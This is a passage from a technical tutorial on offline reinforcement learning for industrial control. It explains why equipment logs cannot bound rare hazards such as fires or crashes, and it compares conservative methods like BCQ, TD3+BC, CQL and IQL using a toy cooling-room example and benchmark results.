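Choosing separate inputs for different groups of predictions improved the scores, but the tests showed that the model still had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained only on data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of actions, and left out about ten times as much rule-based data. They suspected that the fixed rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions that the model couldn't separate their effects. The trials were too short to compare versions, so the team could not measure how much each repair contributed. A strictly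 offline project could not copy the change in training data, because it depended on running the learned controller in the plant.

Sensitivity tests also have gaps. The expected response can be wrong if it comes from a comparison of past records that omits a confounder, such as a heavier load on days when more chillers run. Changing one action at a time also misses combinations. Twelve settings form 66 pairs, and each pair may behave differently at each load and temperature. Above all, the tests cover only the cases someone thought to check. The additive cooling-room model would pass a test in a normal room, where it rates low fan 2 points better than full fan, close to the true difference of 1.84. A test in a hot room would reveal the model's error only if the person writing the test already knew that low fan was dangerous there.

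## What a log can and cannot show about rare hazards

Coverage checks measure how often states and actions appear in the log, not whether the log contains every outcome an action can have. Even the most common action can therefore have a harmful outcome that nobody has recorded.

### Missing actions and missing outcomes

The log has no examples of running the fan on low in a hot room. A count or a density model can detect this gap, but it can't determine whether the action is dangerous.

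Now suppose that running the fan on low in a normal room occasionally lets a faulty power connection overheat and start a fire, which costs 100,000. Full fan always prevents this. If the chance of a fire is one in 20,000 per low-fan step, fires cost 5 per step on average. Low fan saves only 2 per step, so full fan is the better choice. Yet a log with 10,000 such low-fan steps has a 61% chance of containing no fire.

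In that log, low fan in a normal room is the most common state-action pair, and its reward is always −1. It gets the highest density score, and networks trained on the log make similar predictions for it. A policy that uses it can have a coverage ratio close to 1. An engineer who treated high density as evidence of safety would approve the one action that starts fires. Density depends only on states and actions, so the score would be the same if fires were impossible.

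### A penalty based on logged rewards

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate to allow for limited data. One standard penalty on an average reward, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is:

penalty = R × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of records of the state-action pair, δ is the accepted chance of error, and R is the range of possible rewards. The bound holds only if R includes rewards that could occur but are not in the log. Suppose an engineer takes R from the fire-free records of normal rooms, where rewards run from −3 to −1. With 10,000 records and a 5% chance of error, the penalty is 2 × 0.0122, or about 0.024. The learner's cautious estimate for low fan is then −1.024, while the true expected reward is −6. A penalty based on the spread of the logged rewards would be even smaller, because every record of this pair has the same reward.

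Setting R to 100,000 makes the bound valid but doesn't change the decision. The penalty for low fan rises to about 1,220. Full fan has only about 1,110 records in a normal room, so its penalty is about 3,670. The learner still chooses low fan because the operators used it more often. The log contains no evidence that full fan prevents fires, which the learner would need to choose correctly.

### The rule of three

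A clean record does limit how large a risk can be. Let p be the chance of an accident at each step, and suppose the steps are independent. The chance of n steps without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100 trials without an event, it gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

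Multiplying the bound by the cost of an accident gives the largest expected loss that the record leaves plausible. For a cost of 100,000:

| Clean low-fan steps | Time at five minutes per step | Upper bound on the risk per step | Expected loss still plausible, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 days | 1 in 3,333 | 30 |
| 50,000 | 6 months | 1 in 16,667 | 6 |
| 150,000 | 17 months | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
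| 1,500,000 | 14 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 |

After 10,000 clean steps, the plausible loss per step is still 15 times the saving of 2 per step. It takes about 150,000 clean steps to show that the saving outweighs the risk. The number required is three times the cost of an accident divided by the saving per step, so a smaller saving requires a longer record. If the log contains one accident, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 237,000 steps.

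The loss of 30 is an upper limit, and the true loss may be zero. An engineer with good reason to think that fires are impossible does not need to wait 17 months, but that confidence comes from knowing the equipment, not from the log.

### Why correlated records count for less

Records taken five minutes apart are rarely independent. Suppose fires happen only on days with a blocked filter, when every low-fan step has a 10% chance of starting one. A full day of low-fan operation with a blocked filter would almost certainly produce a fire, so 10,000 steps without a fire amount to about 35 days without a blocked filter. The 95% upper bound on the share of days with a blocked filter is then 8.2%. The average risk could therefore be as high as 0.82% per step, about 27 times the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 independent steps.

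That figure applies if operators restart the room after each fire without clearing the filter. If each blocked filter could cause only one fire, clustering would barely affect the average rate. Engineers therefore need to know how long a dangerous condition lasts and whether it can cause repeated accidents.

Some hazards take longer to develop than the log covers. Seventeen months of records from a new fan contain no evidence about a worn bearing in its tenth year, however many steps they include. A log also usually has far fewer records from the conditions that matter most. If only 500 of 150,000 clean steps came from very hot weather, the bound for hot weather is 3/500, or 0.6%. A policy that used low fan more often in hot weather could then have an expected loss of up to 600 per hot-weather step.

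### How many miles a driving record needs

Driving shows how much data is needed to put a low limit on the rate of a serious harm. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

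Any death during the test would increase the distance required. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. The reported injury rate was 77 per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet did no worse.

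Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, about three compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. These differences are far too large to be chance. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistical test. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even if Waymo's cars had had no deaths, we would fall just short of 95% confidence that their death rate was lower.

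Waymo also pools miles from successive software releases. Each release is a new policy, and crash-free miles under an earlier release are evidence about a later one only to the extent that the two drive alike. A policy learned offline from human driving starts with even less evidence, because the logged miles show how often human drivers crashed. The rule of three bounds a new policy's risk only if it takes the same actions in the same conditions as the policy that drove the logged miles.

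The calculation also needs a reliable figure for exposure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that American rules require companies to report automated-vehicle crashes but not the miles driven. A plant that reports incidents carefully but doesn't record its operating hours has the same problem.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the log contains some. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse this problem in neural networks. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. For each step, the learner computes a direction of change, called a *gradient*, from each of many records and averages them. If one record in a million is critical to safety, the rest may add only random variation to the average and nothing useful.

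Liu and Feng compare the ordinary average with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical record to zero. Both have the same expected value, but if one record in a million is critical, the variance of the ordinary average is at least a million times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, so a learner that uses the ordinary average needs at least a million times as many records for the same precision.

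The proof relies on the assumptions that the gradients from ordinary records cancel out on average, and that the typical size of a gradient doesn't depend on whether the record is critical. The second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to their random starting values. The million-fold figure is therefore idealised, but Liu and Feng report actual imbalances above a million to one in safety-critical perception tasks, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle less than a thousand to one. Safer driving worsens the imbalance because it produces fewer critical records.

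Their result suggests training on critical records, but someone has to identify those records first. The result also describes an average over many possible logs. If a particular log has no critical records, the filtered average is exactly zero, with no random variation but also no information.

### Giving critical scenes more weight

*Oversampling* means showing a learner some records more often than others. Guillen-Perez tested it on human driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), learners trained on more than 100,000 recorded scenes and then drove in 1,000 other scenes in a simulator. All used CQL, a pessimistic method that the next section explains. Six of them gave extra weight to critical records, using three kinds of signal:

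- **Danger signs:** hand-written scores for sudden braking or swerving, converging paths, nearness to the road edge, departure from the lane centre, and heavy traffic.
- **Model disagreement:** the spread between the actions predicted by five imitation models, each trained on a different 80% of the data.
- **Rare actions:** how seldom human drivers accelerated or turned as they did at that moment.

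Each signal set the weight either for single moments or for whole scenes. The table shows the percentage of test scenes that ended in a collision:

| Signal | Weights on single moments | Weights on whole scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Model disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rare actions | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The collision rate was 16.0% with equal weights, or 14.0% when the learner also had a term that rewarded imitation. The 14.0% is probably the fairer comparison, since Guillen-Perez describes the weighted learners as using the imitation term too. The fall from 14.0% to 5.5% is much larger than chance variation over 1,000 scenes would explain, but the gap between 5.5% and 6.5% is not. But the learner trained with whole scenes weighted by danger signs left the road in 25.5% of scenes, compared with 24.0% for the equal-weight learner with imitation. The paper gives the number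 of training steps as a million in the main text and 510,000 in the appendix.

The better policies had no additional driving data. They learned more from cases where people had braked or swerved, and they used a reward that penalised getting too close to others. The method assumes that these human responses were good and that future dangers will resemble those in the log. The test scenes were simulated and deliberately difficult, so the 5.5% collision rate does not estimate risk on the road.

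Reweighting or repeating records can't supply an outcome that the log lacks. If none of the 10,000 records of low fan in a normal room includes a fire, and all have a reward of −1, every weighted average of those rewards is also −1.

If the log does contain a fire, weighting the records unequally can distort the estimated risk. Suppose one of the 10,000 records shows a fire and the learner trains on it 100 times as often as on each of the others. Fires then make up about 1% of the training examples instead of 0.01%, and the average loss from fires rises from 10 to about 990 per step. Weights that depend only on the state and action avoid this error if the model can represent each state-action pair separately. If the weights depend on the outcome, the estimates need to be corrected afterwards.

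### What near misses add

An earlier version of Liu and Feng's article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), recommends training on both near misses and crashes. A learner needs examples of escaping danger and of failing to escape it. A crash recording may contain long stretches with nothing useful about the crash, so the whole recording should not automatically count as critical.

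Estimating the accident rate from near misses also requires knowing what fraction of near misses lead to accidents. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 low-fan steps in a normal room produced an overheated connection but no fire. If one in 1,000 such events leads to a fire, the expected loss is 0.2 per step and low fan is worth using. If one in 50 does, the expected loss is 4 per step and low fan is not worth using.

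The log alone is not enough to determine which ratio is right. After 20 overheated connections without a fire, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20 on that ratio. Multiplying by the frequency of near misses gives 3/20 × 20/10,000, or 3/10,000, which is the same bound as before, so the near misses have not reduced the largest plausible loss. They can reduce it if the ratio is estimated from other data, such as laboratory tests of the connection or accident records from many similar plants, and stays the same under the new policy.

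### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

Another remedy is for the learner to compare actions by their *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of all outcomes. At a level of 10%, it is the average of the worst tenth.

Suppose a longer log has 100,000 low-fan steps in a normal room, including one fire. The average reward is −2, which is better than the −3 for full fan. The worst tenth consists of the fire and 9,999 ordinary steps, and its average is:

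(−100,001 − 9,999) / 10,000 = −11

An ordinary learner that compares immediate rewards would choose low fan, while one that uses CVaR would choose full fan. Using CVaR may suit an operator for whom a fire would be ruinous, although it lowers average performance somewhat.

CVaR is another form of reweighting, because it equals the average reward under the least favourable weights, with no outcome getting more than ten times its original weight at the 10% level. In a log without fires, the worst tenth of the rewards for low fan also averages −1, and so does the worst thousandth. A stricter level doesn't help unless the learner's model allows for outcomes missing from the log, and then the result depends on what the model assumes about them.

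### Detecting dead ends in medical records

Medicine is a good test of learning from bad outcomes because hospital records contain many deaths. A *dead end* is a state that leads to a bad final outcome whatever anyone does next. Finding dead ends is easier than finding the best treatment because the learner only has to recognise what to avoid.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends a 2021 method that trains two networks, one whose only reward is −1 for a death and one whose only reward is +1 for survival. Rewards are not discounted, so an accurate estimate from the first network would be minus the probability of death. The method aims to ensure that if an action has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, the policy chooses it at most 20% of the time. The system flags a state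 if the median estimate over all treatments falls below a threshold in both networks.

The 2021 version uses average outcomes. Killian and colleagues estimate the full range of outcomes and use CVaR instead, with a penalty that lowers the values of treatments the records don't support. They used the records of 6,188 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 836 of these patients died. They trained the networks on 75% of the patients and tested them on a separate 20%.

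The new method scored 0.79 and the old one 0.66 on a standard measure of how well a method separates patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Either change alone gave about 0.77, so most of the improvement needed only one of them. The new method also gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average. However, it flagged survivors earlier too, and doctors would have to decide how many false alarms they could accept.

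The method adds earlier warning signs by tracing recorded deaths back to the states that preceded them. This requires enough deaths in the log. About 13.5% of these patients died, and Killian and colleagues also oversampled deaths in training, so the scores may overstate the probability of death. By contrast, if a plant had 6,188 runs with a one-in-20,000 chance of an accident in each, its log would have a 73% chance of containing no accidents. For the network trained on bad outcomes, every record would then have a reward of zero, so the network could not learn any warning signs.

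Even if the log has enough deaths, a warning doesn't show that a treatment caused the danger, because there may be hidden confounding. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments. Their system is better suited to alerting staff that a patient is in danger than to choosing a drug.

### Simulated accidents

Simulation can supply outcomes that the log lacks. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The test provided evidence about fatal crashes without requiring hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but its results depend on accurate reconstructions and realistic behavior by the simulated road users. Because the test used only crashes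 caused by people, it also couldn't reveal new kinds of crashes that only automated vehicles would cause.

Researchers can also search for dangerous situations instead of reconstructing known ones. Liu and Feng trained simulated background vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres, which produces critical events much faster than ordinary traffic does. They warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is. A simulator trained only on an accident-free log has a more basic limitation, because its data don't show how accidents happen.

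An engineer could add simulated fires to the cooling room's training data, but would have to choose how often they occur. Low fan is better if the chance of a fire is below one in 50,000 per step, and full fan is better if it is above that. A log of 10,000 independent steps without a fire makes any chance above about one in 3,333 implausible, but it can't show where the chance lies below that. Low fan would still be the wrong choice if the chance were between one in 50,000 and one in 3,333. The policy therefore depends on the engineer's estimate, which needs evidence of its own, such as tests of the power connection.

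## Learning methods that stay close to the logged actions

No learning algorithm can learn about harms that never happened in the log, but it can avoid choosing actions that the log never contains. The methods in this section all do this by staying close to what the operators did, and each has a setting that controls how close. The simplest method copies the operators' actions.

### Behaviour cloning, the baseline

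Behaviour cloning makes the logged actions as likely as possible under the new policy. If π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s, it solves:

maximise over π: average over the log of ln π(a | s)

For a continuous action such as a fan speed, engineers often minimise the squared difference between the policy's output and the logged action instead. Neither version uses rewards or Q-values, so an overestimated Q-value can't affect the policy.

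As the first section showed, a policy copied from the cooling-room log that always takes the most common action beats the log by 13% without learning anything from the rewards. For this reason, *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built to resemble real logs, compares each method with the working policy after removing that policy's random variation. In one of its datasets, the noisy policies that produced the data scored 1,551 on average, while the same policies without noise scored 2,294. A method that scored 2,000 on that dataset would beat the data but still do worse than the controller already in place.

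Taking the most common action helps only if that action is right. Suppose that in a normal room the operators instead ran the fan on full 90% of the time and on low 10% of the time. Call the resulting log the *overcooling log*. The operators' policy is then worth −28.0, and a policy that copies their most common actions always runs the fan on full and is worth −30. The best policy is still worth −11.65, and the log still contains every action that policy takes.

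Cloning is enough when the operators are close to optimal, or when they usually choose good actions and their mistakes follow no consistent pattern. Engineers can tune it by checking how well it predicts actions in held-out records, without estimating the policy's value. Any method that uses rewards should be expected to outperform cloning.

### Restricting the policy to likely actions

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) comes from the 2019 work by Fujimoto and colleagues that described extrapolation error. It changes both the training targets and the finished policy:

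1. Train a model G that generates random actions like those logged in a given state.
2. In each state, draw n candidate actions from G.
3. Let a second network, ξ, adjust each candidate by at most Φ to raise its Q-value.
4. Pick the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

The training target becomes:

target = r + γ × max over i of Q(s′, aᵢ + ξ(s′, aᵢ)), with each aᵢ drawn from G(s′)

The cooling room has only two settings, so no adjustment is needed. G generates only full fan in a hot room and both settings in a normal one. The additive model from the earlier section still overvalues low fan in a hot room, but it is never a candidate there. The policy uses low fan in a normal room and full fan in a hot one, for a value of −11.65. Without the restriction to G's candidates, the same model led to a policy with a value of −74.62.

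The protection depends on G. Suppose G gives low fan in a hot room a probability of 1/1,002, as in the small-sample correction described earlier, and the policy draws 100 candidates at each step. Low fan will be among the candidates in about 9.5% of hot steps, and the policy will choose it whenever it appears. Drawing fewer candidates reduces this risk but can miss good actions. On the overcooling log, ten candidates would leave out low fan in 35% of normal steps.

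When there are only a few possible actions, a simpler version allows any action whose estimated probability is at least a set fraction of the most common action's probability. A threshold of 0.3 rules out low fan in a hot room. On the overcooling log, it also rules out low fan in a normal room, where the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The result is the always-full policy, which performs worse than the operators.

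TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, replaces the generator with a penalty. TD3 is an online method that trains one network to choose actions and two to estimate Q-values. As Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, explain, TD3+BC subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one:

maximise over π: average over the log of [λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

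Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a is the logged action. The weight λ equals a setting α divided by the average size of the Q-values, so the balance doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Fujimoto and Gu used an α of 2.5.

In the cooling room, let 0 stand for low fan and 1 for full fan, and suppose the equipment rounds the policy's output to the nearer setting. In the additive model, the Q-value of low fan is 1.84 higher than that of full fan in both states. If the Q-value changes evenly between the two settings, the best output in a hot room is 1 − 0.92λ. The Q-values average about 11.8 in absolute value, so λ is about 0.21 and the output is 0.81, which rounds to full. In a normal room, the average logged action is 0.1 and the output falls to 0. The policy is again worth −11.65. If α were above about 6.4, the output in a hot room would be below 0.5 and the fan would run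 on low. If the fan could run at 81%, the policy would use a speed that no operator had tried in a hot room.

### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the Q-values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, give its objective in this form:

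minimise over Q: ½ × average of (y − Q(s, a))² + α × [average of Q(s, a_π) − average of Q(s, a)]

The averages run over the log. The target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the current policy's next action, a is the logged action, and a_π is the action the current policy would take in the same state. The first term is ordinary Q-learning. The second is a penalty, with strength α, that lowers the value of the actions the policy prefers and raises the value of the logged ones. When the policy acts exactly like the operators, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

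Suppose a learner keeps a separate value for each state-action pair and starts them all at zero. At first, low fan has the highest value in a hot room because no record lowers it from zero. The penalty lowers that value at every training step, and no record raises it again. Once it falls below the value of full fan, the policy switches to full fan in a hot room, and the penalty there becomes zero.

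In a normal room, the penalty lowers low fan's value by α/9 and raises full fan's by α. Low fan's value changes less because it has nine times as many records. With α at 1, the estimates are −12.67 for low fan and −13.40 for full fan. The policy still picks low fan, and its actual value is −11.65, about 1 higher than estimated. Above an α of about 1.67, the penalty outweighs the evidence for low fan, and the policy starts to use full fan some of the time. At an α of 5, it uses full fan in 6.7% of normal steps, and this share approaches the operators' 10% as α grows.

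CQL needs a value model that can lower one estimate without changing others. The additive model can't, because lowering its estimate for low fan in a hot room also lowers the estimate for low fan in a normal room by the same amount. The preferred action is therefore the same in both states for any α. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also share parameters between states, so a penalty on one region can affect nearby ones.

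### Learning only from logged actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates unlogged actions. It estimates how good the better logged actions are in each state, using a kind of average called an *expectile*. An expectile minimises squared error, as an ordinary average does, but gives more weight to errors in one direction than the other.

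IQL trains three models. The first is V(s), the value of a state:

minimise over V: average over the log of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ at 0.5, V(s) is the average Q-value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among them. The second model is Q:

minimise over Q: average over the log of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

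IQL replaces the maximum over all actions with V(s′), which depends only on logged actions. It keeps V and Q separate so that Q first averages over the outcomes of each action, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. If a learner applied the expectile directly to individual outcomes, it would give more weight to lucky ones, such as the nine in ten low-fan steps after which the room stays normal.

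For the cooling room, the two equations give:

| τ | Value of the normal state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13.35 (the operators' value) |
| 0.7 | −12.42 |
| 0.9 | −11.86 |
| Approaching 1 | −11.65 |

The last step trains the policy by weighted imitation:

maximise over π: average over the log of exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))) × ln π(a | s)

The difference Q − V is the action's *advantage*. Actions with a higher advantage get more weight, and β sets how much more. When β is zero, the method is behaviour cloning. In a hot room, every record shows full fan, so the policy learns full fan whatever the weights. In a normal room, with τ at 0.7 and β at 3, each low-fan record gets about 250 times the weight of a full-fan record, and the policy uses full fan in 0.04% of steps. The policy's value is −11.66.

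When τ is 0.5, IQL estimates the Q-values of the operators' policy and improves on that policy once. Prudencio and colleagues class such "one-step" methods as a separate family. One step is enough here, since under the operators' policy low fan in a normal room has a Q-value of −13.16 and full fan −15.01. It may not be enough if an action is good only when better actions follow it.

### What caution costs

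All these methods can find the policy worth −11.65. They also find it in the harmless version of the room, because both versions produce the same log. Always running the fan on low would be worth −10 there. The cautious policy is worth 1.65 less because it runs the fan on full in every hot step (about one step in eleven), when low would be enough.

In the dangerous room, the cautious policy does better than always-low by 62.97 (−11.65 versus −74.62). Always-low is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the room is dangerous is below about 2.6%, so an engineer who is 95% sure that low fan is harmless should still choose the cautious policy. A smaller penalty for a shutdown or a larger saving would raise that threshold. None of the methods makes this comparison, and they avoid the missing action however much it would save.

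Retraining the cautious policy on its own records also won't recover the loss, because the policy never runs the fan on low in a hot room, so those records will have the same gap.

A second cost arises when the log does contain the better action but the method stays too close to the common one. The table applies one setting of each method to the original log and to the overcooling log, where the operators' policy is worth −28.0:

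| Method and setting | Original log | Overcooling log |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, most common action | −11.65 | −30 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | −11.65 | −30 |
| TD3+BC, α = 2.5 | −11.65 | −30 |
| CQL, α = 1 | −11.65 | −24.6 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 3 | −11.66 | −12.06 |

The comparison shows that a setting that works on one log can fail on another from the same equipment. It doesn't rank the methods, because other settings would change the second column. On the overcooling log, for example, CQL with an α of 0.2 would use low fan in 99% of normal steps, and IQL with a β of 1 would use it in only 44%.

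### Setting the degree of caution

The settings have confusingly similar names. A larger α makes TD3+BC less cautious and CQL more cautious.

| Method | Less cautious with | More cautious with |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | More candidates, larger Φ or a lower threshold | Fewer candidates, smaller Φ or a higher threshold |
| TD3+BC | Larger α | Smaller α |
| CQL | Smaller α | Larger α |
| IQL | Larger τ and β | Smaller τ and β |

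Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, place several kinds of caution on one scale. Their policy takes each action with a probability proportional to:

exp(Q(s, a) / α) × π_log(a | s)^(λ/α)

Here π_log is the estimated logging policy, α sets how strongly the policy favors actions with high Q-values, and λ sets how strongly it favors actions the operators chose often. Suppose low fan's Q-value in a normal room is 2 higher than full fan's, α is 1, and the operators chose low fan 10% of the time. With λ at 0, the policy ignores how common each logged action is and chooses low fan 88% of the time. With λ at 1, which matches the weighting in IQL's last step, it chooses low fan 45% of the time. With λ at 2, it does so 8% of the time, and larger values bring it closer to always choosing the most common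 action.

Their method, ACPO, adjusts λ during training so that the likelihood of the policy's actions under the estimated logging policy stays, on average, at or above a chosen level. In their experiments, λ typically rose early, when the value estimates were poor, and fell later. The engineer still has to decide how cautious the policy should be, but does so by choosing this level rather than λ.

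Some signs of a bad setting are visible without running the policy. With too little caution, Q-values keep rising during training or exceed what is physically possible. In the cooling room, the reward at each step is at most −1 and no policy can do better than −10 in total, so the earlier estimate of −5.26 from the learner with separate values would have been a clear warning. The additive model's prediction of exactly −10 would have passed this check. Other signs are policies that differ widely between training runs, or that often choose actions to which the cloned policy assigns very low probability.

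An overly cautious policy chooses nearly the same actions as a clone of the operators, and its estimated value is close to theirs. This result may also be correct if the operators were already good.

Choosing settings by running several versions in a plant and keeping the best brings back the trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid, and the least cautious version is the most likely to cause harm. A later section covers ways to choose settings from the log alone, but most published comparisons don't use them. They test every version in a simulator and report the best, which makes the methods look better than they would in a plant.

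### Results on the standard benchmark

Most of the early evidence comes from D4RL, a 2020 collection of datasets for simulated robots. Han and colleagues list scores for the four methods on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Averaged by type of task, they are:

| Tasks | BCQ | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9 datasets) | 66.9 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
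| Mazes (6 datasets) | 23.8 | 27.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Kitchen tasks (2 datasets) | 14.8 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 49.5 |

The last three methods score about the same on walking and running tasks but differ in mazes, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The log contains no complete good route, so the learner has to join parts of different runs. In the four larger mazes, TD3+BC scored between 0 and 10.6, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 72.2. Staying close to the logged action in each state works poorly when most of those actions were taken on the way to other places.

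These results suggest that CQL and IQL are the best general choices. But many D4RL datasets include records from a learner's training and contain plenty of exploration, which is rare in plant operators' logs.

### Results on narrower logs

NeoRL's datasets come from policies at about 25%, 50% or 75% of expert performance, with little or no added noise. Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in the final version of *NeoRL* (2022), compared the gains over the logged performance with those on D4RL for the same three robots and medium-quality data:

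| Robot | BCQ on D4RL | BCQ on NeoRL | CQL on D4RL | CQL on NeoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 6.6 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Hopper | 22.5 | 5.7 | 54.6 | 22.5 |
| Walker | 42.3 | 18.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |

Every gain in the table shrank, and CQL's gain on the walker fell by more than three quarters. More data of the same kind did not restore the gains. Increasing the data from 100 to 1,000 runs helped most methods, but a further increase to 10,000 helped only some, as expected if the extra runs repeated the same actions.

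The 2021 version of the benchmark gives raw scores on a simulated industrial process with delayed rewards and complex noise, modelled on equipment such as gas turbines and chemical reactors. The scores below are in thousands, for policies trained on 999 runs, and a random policy scores −318:

| Quality of the data | Working policy | Cloning | CQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −344 | −340 | −341 | −411 |
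| Medium | −283 | −382 | −279 | −863 |
| High | −220 | −221 | −214 | −411 |

BCQ did worse than random on all nine datasets for this process. CQL beat the working policy on seven, usually by a few percent and at best by 13%. On the largest high-quality dataset, with 9,999 runs, CQL was 27% worse than the controller it was meant to improve. CQL did better at managing stored hot and chilled water in a simulated group of buildings, where it beat cloning on eight of nine datasets and BCQ did so on two. Qin and colleagues found that CQL beat cloning on 84% of all 51 datasets, while BCQ did so on 45%.

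CQL's lead depended on testing in the simulator. The 2022 version ranked ten policies and methods on 52 tasks, first choosing each method's settings by running the policies and then by two ways of estimating performance from logged data. Lower ranks are better:

| | Settings chosen by running the policies | Chosen from logs, first estimator | Chosen from logs, second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
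| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Working policy without noise | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| BCQ | 6.08 | 6.10 | 5.85 |

CRR trains its policy by weighted imitation, as IQL does in its last step. When the settings had to be chosen from logs, cloning ranked above every other learning method and roughly level with the existing controller. This ranking is more relevant to a plant than the first, because a plant also has to choose its settings from logs. CQL apparently had a good policy among its candidates, but nobody could have reliably identified it without a trial.

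### Newer evidence from near-industrial tasks

NeoRL-2, from 2025, goes further towards plant conditions. Its seven simulated tasks include long delays, outside disturbances and safety limits, and deterministic controllers produced all the logs. Most tasks have 100,000 training records, but the fusion task has only 2,000. The table combines the results of Gao and colleagues with those that Han and colleagues later reported for ACPO:

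| Task | Logged data | Cloning | CQL | TD3+BC | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Insulin dosing | 73.9 | 75.1 | 11.0 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 33.7 |
| Two masses on springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 61.8 |
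| Half-cheetah with safety limit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| Average | 60.9 | 62.1 | 56.7 | 64.1 | 73.2 |

TD3+BC beat the logged data on six of the seven tasks, and CQL did so on four. That reverses their order on D4RL, but the reversal is largely due to insulin dosing. Without that task, CQL averages 64.3 and TD3+BC 62.4. CQL's failure at insulin dosing still matters, because the average hides a failure that could harm a patient. Of the nine methods that Gao and colleagues tested, only cloning and TD3+BC, the two with an explicit imitation term, did not collapse on this task. ACPO, which trains its policy only on logged actions, also did well. This suggests that penalising Q-values alone was not enough to keep the policy near safe doses, although no experiment isolated the cause.

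Most of the improvements were small. TD3+BC gained more than five points over the data on two tasks, and CQL on three. None of the nine methods gained that much on more than half the tasks. ACPO did better, gaining more than five points on five of the seven tasks, but its results are averages of only three training runs per task and vary a good deal between runs. On the task with a safety limit, where a breach ends the run with a large penalty, every method in the table did worse than the controller that produced the log.

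Neither NeoRL-2 comparison includes IQL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) tests it on the older NeoRL, but only on the three simulated robots. IQL's strong record in mazes is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform in process control. A later section covers a test of CQL and IQL on real cooling equipment.

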